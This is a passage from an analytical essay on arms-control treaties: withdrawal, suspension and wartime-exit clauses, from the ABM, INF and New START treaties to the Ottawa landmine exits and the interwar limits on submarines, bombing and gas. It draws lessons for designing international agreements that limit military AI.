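The clauses had lasted fourteen years because Britain and France could enforce them together. Once France was unable to fight and Britain was unwilling to fight alone, Russia's opponents could use the requirement of unanimous consent to influence the form of its release, but not to prevent it. Russia was slow to use its freedom and still had no real battle fleet in the Black Sea when it went to war with the Ottomans in 1877. The victors had imposed the limit on a defeated state, so the case is a better guide to unequal settlements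 than to limits that states accept freely.

### North Korea and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's supreme-interests clause twice. In March 1993, after international inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it gave the required three months' notice. On 11 June, one day before the notice expired, it suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States. Further talks led to a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its known plutonium production in return for energy assistance. The notice period had given the United States time to bargain, as advocates of such periods hope.

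The freeze broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the theory that only one day of the 1993 notice remained. It cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency, according to Finke. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not provide for pausing one. If the 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give another three months' notice.

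Many other parties have never accepted the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as still in violation of the treaty. The legal dispute made little practical difference. A new notice period would have ended in April 2003, more than three years before North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

As this history shows, a state can cheat on a treaty in secret, then use the exit clause once it is discovered. The earlier comparison treated cheating and open withdrawal as alternatives, so it left out this sequence.

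No other state has withdrawn from the treaty in more than half a century. That is a strong record, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty never bound three of the governments that most wanted nuclear weapons.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences so that neither superpower could shield itself from retaliation. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. In his public statement, which Finke quotes, Bush argued that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

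That fits the clause only loosely, since the clause required extraordinary events that had already jeopardized a party's supreme interests. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake, but his government did not contest the American right to leave. Because only the United States was entitled to judge its reasons, a stricter standard in the text would probably have changed only the wording of the notice.

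The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was lawful and orderly, and it completely ended the treaty's limit on missile defences. Crews began building interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end. Russia responded by announcing that it would no longer observe START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

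Joining the treaty also took more domestic approval than leaving it. The US Senate had approved it in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, but Bush withdrew without asking for a vote. Members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal court dismissed the case. A country could make its own withdrawal harder by requiring its legislature's consent, even where the treaty itself provides no check.

### The INF Treaty

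The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence officials later dated the missile's development to the mid-2000s. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so detection may have taken several years.

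In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its own duties immediately, citing the alleged breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a range the treaty had banned. The notice period preserved very little restraint, because the suspension had already released the United States from its duties.

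If the American accusation is correct, Russia secretly broke the treaty when it could have left lawfully with only six months' notice. It had a reason to leave, since Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have. But withdrawing from a two-state treaty also frees the rival. By cheating, Russia could develop its missile while the United States remained bound. The earlier calculation left out this benefit, which makes cheating more attractive even when the notice period is short.

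China's missile force also contributed to the American decision, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many of the missiles it banned. After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did first. It withdrew that promise in August 2025.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended by up to five. The two governments agreed to the full five-year extension in 2021, days before the treaty would have lapsed.

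New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, alleging American non-compliance, though his government promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired. The treaty had no suspension clause, so Russia needed a ground in general treaty law. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data. Both governments still claimed to observe the limits, but each had lost much of its ability to check the other.

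By suspending New START instead of withdrawing from it, Russia escaped inspections and data exchanges while the ceiling on American warheads remained legally in force. The Vienna Convention requires states to refrain during a suspension from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption, but it sets no deadline for resuming the treaty.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Neither government had to give notice, allege a breach or name an extraordinary event. The text permitted no further extension, so keeping the limits would have required a new agreement or matching promises.

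Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) reports Moscow's claim that it received no answer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, says the United States was not interested because China's nuclear build-up had made it unwilling to restrict its own arsenal. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, a Russian diplomat accused the United States of wanting to be free to use its spare nuclear capacity.

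Reports also differ on whether the two governments reached an informal understanding. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant later wrote that the countries had no tacit arrangement and were not negotiating one. Even if the deal existed, it would have expired in August.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint declaration, they promised to "engage in dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing nuclear proliferation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced no concrete agreement on nuclear arms.

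A replacement will be harder to negotiate than an extension would have been, because it may need the cooperation of five governments instead of two. Trump wants China included. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and China wants them to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit, according to Kang. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account, and France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

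## What war does to a treaty, and the landmine ban since 2025

None of the states in those cases was fighting another party to the treaty when it left. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open any question about a treaty that arises from the outbreak of hostilities between states. The International Law Commission had decided in 1963 to leave the subject out of its draft, because covering it would have meant examining when the UN Charter permits force. Governments added Article 73 at the conference that completed the text.

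The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2004 and finished in 2011 with 18 draft articles and an annex, according to Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary law, and the Commission admits that in places it found little state practice to restate.

### How to tell whether a treaty continues

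Under the central rule of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), war does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, whether between enemies or between a state at war and one at peace. The Commission chose not to go further and presume that treaties continue, because it was not sure that existing law supported that presumption. Earlier, in 1817, a British admiralty court had held that the first hostilities dissolved treaty obligations, and as late as 1929 the US Supreme Court thought that war annulled alliances and other political treaties.

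To find out whether a treaty survives a war, a lawyer starts with its text. If the treaty has a provision on armed conflict, that provision applies. Otherwise, the lawyer interprets the text by the ordinary rules and, if the answer is still unclear, weighs the treaty's subject, purpose, content and number of parties against the extent, intensity and length of the war. The Commission remarks that drafters rarely specify what should happen in wartime, and calls specifying this "a practice worth encouraging".

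The annex lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue, at least in part, during war. They include treaties on the law of armed conflict, human rights, the environment, boundaries and diplomatic relations, as well as "multilateral law-making treaties", which set general rules for future conduct. A state can rebut this presumption that a treaty continues.

Arms control is not on the list. A rule about how armies may use AI in battle would probably count as law of armed conflict and so continue. A compute cap is harder to classify. If many states joined one, they could call it a law-making treaty, and the Commission also wants to limit a war's effect on treaties that include many states outside the war. A cap agreed only between the United States and China would have neither advantage. It would look more like the political agreements that the older cases treated as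 ended by war, so its drafters would be wise to specify what happens if the two countries fight.

A state that wants to end or suspend a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties. The notice takes effect when they receive it, without the three-month wait that the Vienna Convention normally requires. Another party may object within a reasonable time. The dispute then stays open until the states settle it peacefully, which could take years during a war.

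### Self-defence and aggression

The Commission gives the victim of an attack more freedom than the attacker. Under Article 14, a state lawfully defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence. It may not terminate the treaty or use this right to escape rules designed for armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians.

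A government under attack could plausibly argue that a compute cap stopped it from building defences it needed. It would have a much weaker argument against a ban on a particular battlefield use of AI, because the states that accepted such a ban would have had war in mind. The articles set no threshold for how strong the conflict between treaty and defence must be, and the state under attack would be the first to judge it.

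Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending, leaving or suspending a treaty because of the war it started, if doing so would benefit it. The rule is hard to apply because each side will usually call the other the aggressor. The Commission concedes that the matter remains "in limbo" until the UN Security Council decides, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto such a decision. In a war between the leading AI powers, the rule would therefore probably give the victim little more than a legal argument.

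### Clauses that bar exit in wartime

Some treaties include a clause that keeps a state that withdraws during a war bound until that war ends. The main examples are treaties on weapons and the conduct of war. The table compares their exit clauses with the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no such rule.

| Treaty | Notice | If the departing state is at war |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | 1 year | A notice given during a conflict has no effect until peace is concluded |
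| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | No special rule |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 1980 | 1 year | If it is at war when the year ends, its duties continue until the conflict or occupation ends |
| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997 | 6 months | If it is at war when the six months end, the exit waits for the end of the conflict |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 6 months | The same as in the Ottawa convention |
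| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | If it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until it is no longer a party to an armed conflict |

Under the Geneva Conventions, the bar on wartime withdrawal applies if the state is at war when it gives notice. Under the four later treaties with a bar, it applies if the state is at war when the notice period expires, so a government that gives notice in peacetime can still remain bound if war breaks out before then. To be sure of being free of the treaty during a war, the government has to give notice at least six months before the war begins under the Ottawa convention, and at least a year before under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or the nuclear ban treaty.

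A state can leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without giving reasons, while the Ottawa convention requires a full explanation. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a departing state's duties also continue after the fighting ends, until protected people have been released and returned. The nuclear ban treaty combines the wartime bar with a supreme-interests clause, so a state at war could invoke its supreme interests and still remain bound. Nobody has tested that combination. The treaty has 75 parties, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), and none is nuclear-armed.

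If the planned instrument on autonomous weapons becomes a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the convention's withdrawal rules would apply to it too. A state would have to give one year's notice to leave, and could not leave while it was at war.

### Five departures in peacetime

The Ottawa convention is the best test so far of a ban that applies in wartime. States signed it in December 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than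 55 million mines. This is a deep commitment in the sense used earlier, at least for armies that had relied on mines.

No party left the landmine ban for a quarter of a century. In March 2025 Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly announced that they would leave, and the Finnish parliament voted to follow on 19 June, as reported in Antena 3's *Zelenski a semnat decretul pentru retragerea Ucrainei din Tratatul care interzice minele*. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates of the formal notices: 27 June for the three Baltic states, 10 July for Finland and 20 August for Poland. None of the five went to war in the six months after giving notice, so the exits took effect on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026 respectively.

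All five governments cited their worsening security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to UN News (2025). Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines in Ukraine on a very large scale. Critics dispute the military case. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complains in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) that during Poland's withdrawal nobody produced data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. He may be right about the debate, but the governments did not have to win it to leave. The convention requires a departing state to explain its reasons, but the other parties cannot reject them.

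Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. It gave notice in September 2024, also citing the threat from Russia, and on 6 March 2025 became the first country to leave the treaty. Its closest neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined.

The five states that left the landmine ban still belong to a protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as do Russia and Ukraine. The protocol permits antipersonnel mines but restricts them, for instance by requiring armies to make them detectable and to mark or fence many minefields.

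### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, two days after the Baltic notices. The foreign ministry argued that Russia had gained an asymmetric advantage through its mass use of mines, that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine joined, and that the convention now restricted Ukraine's right of self-defence (*Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, Ukrainska Pravda, 2025).

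A withdrawal could not have taken effect until the war was over, which is probably why Ukraine's government changed course within weeks and announced a suspension instead. On 15 July the Ukrainian parliament passed a law suspending the convention on the ground of a fundamental change of circumstances, according to Ukrainian Military Pages' *Ukraine Officially Halts Compliance with Anti-Personnel Mine Ban* (2025). Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention* reports that 299 members voted in favour and that the suspension is to last until Russia's armed aggression completely stops. The UN circulated Ukraine's notice on 21 July as *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025). The one-sentence notice invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article and gives 17 July as the date of the decision.

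The legal case for the suspension is weak. The Ottawa convention has no suspension clause, and the other parties did not consent. Russia's conduct cannot count as a material breach because Russia is not a party. The remaining legal grounds are changed circumstances and self-defence.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances, does not apply to armed conflict. The law does not clearly support so broad a claim, because the 2011 articles expressly leave changed circumstances available as a separate ground during a war. A narrower and stronger objection is that Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee. The negotiators of the Ottawa convention foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about leaving during one, and Ukraine joined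 in 2006 knowing that Russia had not.

The self-defence argument has a similar weakness. Article 14 of the Commission's text would let a victim of aggression suspend an incompatible treaty, but not provisions that states designed for armed conflict. A ban on using a weapon "under any circumstances", with a clause that keeps states bound in wartime, looks like such a provision. Ukraine's best argument is that the convention unfairly restrains the country under attack while leaving the attacker free. The rule against benefit to an aggressor does not correct this, because Russia had no duties under the convention to escape.

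Several parties sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the convention. In December 2025 the annual meeting of the parties affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to engage further within it, according to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes the negotiations over this wording as challenging. Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also reject the suspension. By August 2026 Ukraine had still not submitted a notice of withdrawal, so the other parties consider it fully bound, though Ukraine considers itself temporarily free of its obligations.

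The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) calls Ukraine the first state to refuse the convention's obligations during an ongoing armed conflict. Ukraine had already breached the convention before it formally suspended it in July 2025. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine requested and received antipersonnel mines from the United States in November and December 2024, although the convention forbids parties to acquire them. Ukraine had also missed a 2010 deadline to destroy more than 3.3 million stockpiled mines.

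### Production and use since the exits

The evidence of Ukrainian use became firmer over the following year. In October 2025 the Lieber Institute's commentators had no information about actual use. By December, Human Rights Watch described a growing number of photographs and videos that indicated new use, though its scale was unclear. In November 2026 *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, stated that Ukraine was using and producing antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Russian state agency TASS has an obvious interest in the subject, but the details it quotes from the same report in *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) fit that account. They include mass production by a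 volunteer 3D-printing organization since at least June 2025, the month before the suspension.

Ukraine has kept some of the convention's other duties. Mine Action Review records that it cleared substantially more mined land in 2025, and its clearance deadline is in 2033. It also received 28 percent of the world's funding for mine clearance and related work that year. Clearing its own farmland serves Ukraine's interests whatever the convention requires, so the legal duty may no longer have much force of its own. Even so, Ukraine's case shows that a state can drop the burdensome part of a treaty in wartime and keep performing the rest.

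The states that left lawfully are moving more slowly. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and production may start at the end of 2026. Polish officials have also suggested mining the country's borders and supplying allied states, as The National reports. Finland expects to start making a million mines of its own in 2028. Lithuania has opened talks with Poland and Ukraine about production, and Latvia reportedly wants to use EU funds to buy mines, according to Portal Obronny. *Landmine Monitor* 2026 does not list any of the five states that left as a recent user.

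The convention had 166 parties in December 2025. It has since lost five and gained Lebanon, so it now has 162. The 35 states outside it include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel.

### Whether a wartime bar brings exit forward

The bar on leaving the treaty during war may have caused the peacetime exits. It gives governments a reason to leave before fighting starts, and the states nearest to Russia did so.

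A bar on leaving a treaty during war can make some governments leave sooner, as an invented example shows. Suppose a banned weapon is worth 100 to a government in war and nothing in peace, and leaving the treaty loses it 20 in goodwill. Without the bar, the government could give notice on the first day of a war and lose only 30 of the 100 during the notice period, so it would leave in advance only if it put the chance of war above 40 percent. With the bar, waiting means fighting without the weapon, so it would leave in advance if it put the chance above 20 percent. The bar therefore brings exit forward only for governments that put the chance between 20 and 40 percent. Those with lower estimates stay in and are bound if war comes, while those with higher estimates would have left early anyway.

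This assumes that a government at war obeys the bar on wartime withdrawal. If it could instead declare a suspension on the first day of fighting, losing 30 in goodwill, it would leave in advance only if it put the chance of war above about 67 percent. Tolerating Ukraine's suspension might have given nervous members a reason to stay in peacetime, but the convention would then have offered little protection in a war. The other parties rejected the suspension, which upheld the bar but also preserved the incentive to leave early.

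The landmine exits fit this reasoning, but the need for time to prepare explains them at least as well. The Ottawa convention bans production and stockpiling as well as use, and armies need time to make mines, train soldiers and prepare positions. If a weapon takes longer to produce than the war is likely to last, a state gains nothing by waiting for war before it leaves, whether or not the treaty bars wartime withdrawal. The threshold in the example is then 20 percent in both cases. Finland's plan to start production two years after leaving suggests that preparation mattered a good deal. The five governments cited the Russian threat, which is compatible with either explanation.

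Other cases also suggest caution about this inference. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties without being at war with Russia, and neither treaty barred withdrawal during war, so governments also leave arms treaties for other reasons. The timing doesn't fit the inference well either. If fear of being trapped had been the main motive, 2022 would have been an obvious time to leave, but the five states waited until 2025. A proper test would compare two similar treaties, one that bars wartime withdrawal and one that doesn't, among states that face the same threat, but no such pair exists.

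The states that stayed or joined are further evidence. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the convention, although the same bar on leaving during a conflict applies to it. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, even though the bar would keep it from leaving until the fighting stopped. The total of 162 remaining parties is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them do not expect an invasion and have little use for mines. Parties that start fighting are the cases to watch. Investigators have received reports, so far unconfirmed, of mine use on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which are both parties.

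The bar on leaving during a war probably gave worried governments a deadline, while Russia's invasion made them want to leave. Such a bar could matter more for some AI limits than it did for mines. An army with a trained model could put it to a forbidden use within days, so it could wait until war came to leave a ban on that use, unless a bar forced it to decide in peacetime. A compute cap is closer to the landmine case. Building data centers and training a model take time, so a government that wanted the result early in a war would have to leave well before the war, with or without a bar.

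### Restraint outside the treaty

Supporters of the convention argue that its influence always extended beyond its members. In its statement to the *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026*, Norwegian People's Aid told the parties that the convention had created a norm and a stigma reaching far beyond them. Landmine Monitor (2022) had found that most of the 33 states then outside the convention followed its key provisions. Global Rift says the major powers also largely avoided using antipersonnel mines for years.

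If that is right, a deployment limit could restrain a rival that refused to sign it. But a state at peace has little reason to lay mines, so much of this restraint required no sacrifice. The behaviour of non-members at war is better evidence, and it is discouraging. Russia has mined Ukraine extensively, and Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have also used antipersonnel mines recently. The United States had restricted its use without joining, but the Trump administration reversed those limits in 2025. *Landmine Monitor* 2026, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa convention does not cover antivehicle mines, but the episode hardly suggests a growing reluctance to use mines in general.

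A norm could also bind states legally if it became customary law. The 2011 articles preserve any duty a state has independently of a treaty it has left or suspended, so a customary ban on antipersonnel mines would still apply to Finland and Poland. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* doubts that such a ban exists. It mentions Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea, none of which has joined the convention, and says it would be hard to insist that Finland or Lithuania still had to observe the ban once its withdrawal took effect.

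## Limits on warships, submarines, bombing and gas, 1922 to 1945

Nobody knows how the landmine ban would fare in a general war, but the Second World War showed how some earlier limits fared. Between 1922 and 1936 governments restricted the building of warships and the use of submarines and poison gas, but failed to agree a treaty on bombing cities. The warship limits had largely collapsed before the war began. A German submarine broke the submarine rules on the first day of war with Britain, and restraint in bombing gradually disappeared over months. The armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other during the war, apart from a few small or disputed incidents.

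### Warships and the escalator clause

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships, mainly battleships. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) capped each fleet's replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. That is a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

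The parties also abandoned their existing building programmes. This was a deep commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense, since the United States gave up most of the capital ships it was building. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because of these American cuts. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that the Americans would have to reduce their fleet in return, which would make it less of a threat in the Pacific.

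The treaty defined a capital ship as one that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than 8 inches. It also capped aircraft carriers but did not limit the number of smaller ships. The navies therefore competed in cruisers, many of them designed for exactly 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

Some cruisers secretly exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* entered service in 1931, but the British discovered that it was well over the limit only nearly five years later, when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and outsiders could easily count ships but could not weigh them.

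The five powers met again in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* generally postponed the replacement of old battleships until after 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not, so the three had to allow for the possibility that a country not bound by these ceilings would build more.

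Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty was an escalator clause. If a party judged that new construction by an outside power materially affected its national security, it could raise its own tonnage in the class concerned. It had to tell the other two parties how much it was adding and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. An escalator clause lets a worried party build more without withdrawing, and it preserves the ratio among the members even though the ceiling rises.

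The clause was of no use to a member that objected to the ratio itself. Japan had secured a limit of about 70 percent of American tonnage in the smaller classes, but many of its naval officers thought this too low, and by 1934 opponents of the treaties dominated the navy. The Japanese government asked for equality with Britain and the United States but did not get it.

The Washington treaty was to last at least until 31 December 1936, and any party could end it on two years' notice. Finke explains that the party did not have to give a reason, and that a single notice would end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the end of 1936.

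Finke considers the treaty a relative success. He would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The treaty's history gives him some support, because no party could lawfully leave for about 14 years and none repudiated the treaty in that time, even after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. But budgets were tight and tension between the naval powers was fairly low in the 1920s, and Japan left as soon as the text allowed.

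Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty in 1936 that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not total tonnage. It cut the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, unless another Washington power refused to follow. Japan refused, so the limit returned to 16. In 1938 the three powers used the treaty's escalator provisions to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000. By then Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

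### Submarine rules that lasted hours

The London treaty of 1930 also contained rules on submarine attacks that had no expiry date. When the rest of the treaty was about to expire, the parties restated these rules in a protocol of November 1936. Germany accepted the protocol the same month, and nearly fifty states had accepted it by 1939.

The protocol required a submarine to follow the same rules as a surface warship. It could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only in suitable weather and close to land or another vessel. A submarine had no room for a merchant crew and was easy to sink on the surface, so a commander who obeyed the rules gave up most of what made the weapon useful.

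On 3 September 1939, a few hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. The submarine's captain had orders to respect the rules and said afterwards that he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany then relaxed its orders in stages. Meanwhile, Britain was arming merchant ships and telling their crews to report submarines by radio and ram them if possible, which made the ships harder to treat as civilian vessels. By August 1940 Germany had declared the waters around Britain a zone where its submarines would sink ships on sight.

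In the spring of 1940, Britain allowed its submarines to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway. The United States Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, without first loosening its limits in stages.

After the war the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. It did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that sinking neutral ships without warning in the declared zones had violated the protocol. The tribunal sentenced him to ten years for other crimes. It declined to base the sentence on breaches of the submarine rules, citing the British order for the Skagerrak and testimony from the American admiral Chester Nimitz about the Pacific. The rule was still law,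 but the victors' own conduct had made it very difficult to punish anyone for breaking it.

### Bombing without a treaty

In 1923, a commission of jurists at The Hague drafted rules for air warfare that prohibited bombing meant to terrorize civilians and confined attacks to military objectives. No government brought the rules into force. Many officers and politicians in the interwar years did not share the principle behind them and argued that the threat of destroying cities would deter war or end it quickly.

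Even so, Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians in undefended cities, and Britain and Germany both accepted on condition that their enemies did the same. The British air force spent the first months of the war attacking warships and dropping leaflets. Germany did not show Poland the same restraint, and bombed Warsaw heavily in September.

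German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the next day the British cabinet authorized raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr. On 24 August German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and on 7 September Germany began its sustained attack on London. In February 1942 the British air staff directed its bombers to aim chiefly at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. By 1945 American aircraft were burning down Japanese cities.

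The limit on bombing had no clear boundary. At each step a government could describe its action as a response to the last one or as an attack on a military target that happened to be in a city. The limit also depended on accuracy that the bombers did not have. A British study of 1941 found that only a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

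### The Geneva Protocol's conditional ban on gas

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons. It doesn't prohibit making or storing them, and it provides for no inspectors. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, among others, joined with reservations saying that the ban bound them only towards other parties, and would lapse towards any enemy that used gas or whose allies did. The protocol was therefore a promise among these states not to use gas first.

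*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) distinguishes two ways in which the law of war depends on reciprocity. A rule may apply only between states that have both accepted it, and a state may stop observing a rule after its enemy breaks it. The reservations to the protocol wrote both conditions into the law. They also made stockpiles legitimate, since a state that was allowed to retaliate needed the weapons to do so.

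The ban on gas failed where the victim could not retaliate with gas. Italy was a party to the protocol when it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Ethiopia had just joined. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, though not on oil, and it lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937.

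In Europe the main powers all had gas and expected the others to use it. Britain planned to spray it on the beaches if Germany invaded in 1940. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies did not possess, although its leaders seem to have feared that the Allies had them too. None of these powers used gas in combat on any significant scale. But Germany murdered more than a million people with gas in the extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

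Fear of retaliation explains much of this contrast, but not American conduct in the Pacific. The United States had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against a gas attack. American officers studied using gas against dug-in troops, but the United States did not use it.

### Legro on norms, advantage and military culture

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) and in earlier work on the Second World War. He asked why states dropped some limits and kept others in the same war, although their military planners thought all three were significant.

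The strength of these norms did not predict which would last longest. Legro judged strength by how specific a rule was, how long it had endured and how widely states accepted it. On that measure the submarine rules were strongest, the gas ban came next and the restraint on bombing was weakest. But the submarine rules failed almost at once, while the gas ban held.

Military advantage is not a complete explanation either. Germany entered the war with only a few dozen ocean-going submarines, too few to cut off Britain, and Britain expanded its bombing when its bombers could hardly find their targets. A government waiting only for the best moment would probably have waited longer in both cases.

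Legro's own explanation is organizational culture, the beliefs about how to fight that a military service builds into its planning, training and equipment. Services that had organized themselves around a weapon pressed to use it. The German navy's submarine arm had prepared for war on merchant shipping, while the British navy thought in terms of battle fleets and regarded submarines as an accessory. The British air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had given more weight to supporting the army. Neither country's army was keen on gas, which was awkward to handle and slowed an advance.

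He measures culture from the services' behaviour before the war rather than inferring it from the result. But he studies only three weapons and a few countries, and the explanations overlap. Germany's submarine officers favoured attacks on shipping partly because Britain depended on imports, which gave Germany a real strategic advantage. Italy and Japan also used gas only against enemies that could not retaliate. Culture probably explains how hard a service pushed against a limit, and the enemy's ability to retaliate probably explains how much harm pushing would bring.

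If Legro is right, a deployment limit is easier to keep when governments adopt it before their armed forces have reorganized around the system. A ban adopted after an army has written AI into its doctrine and procurement would face the same problem as the submarine rules.

### Morrow's data on compliance in war

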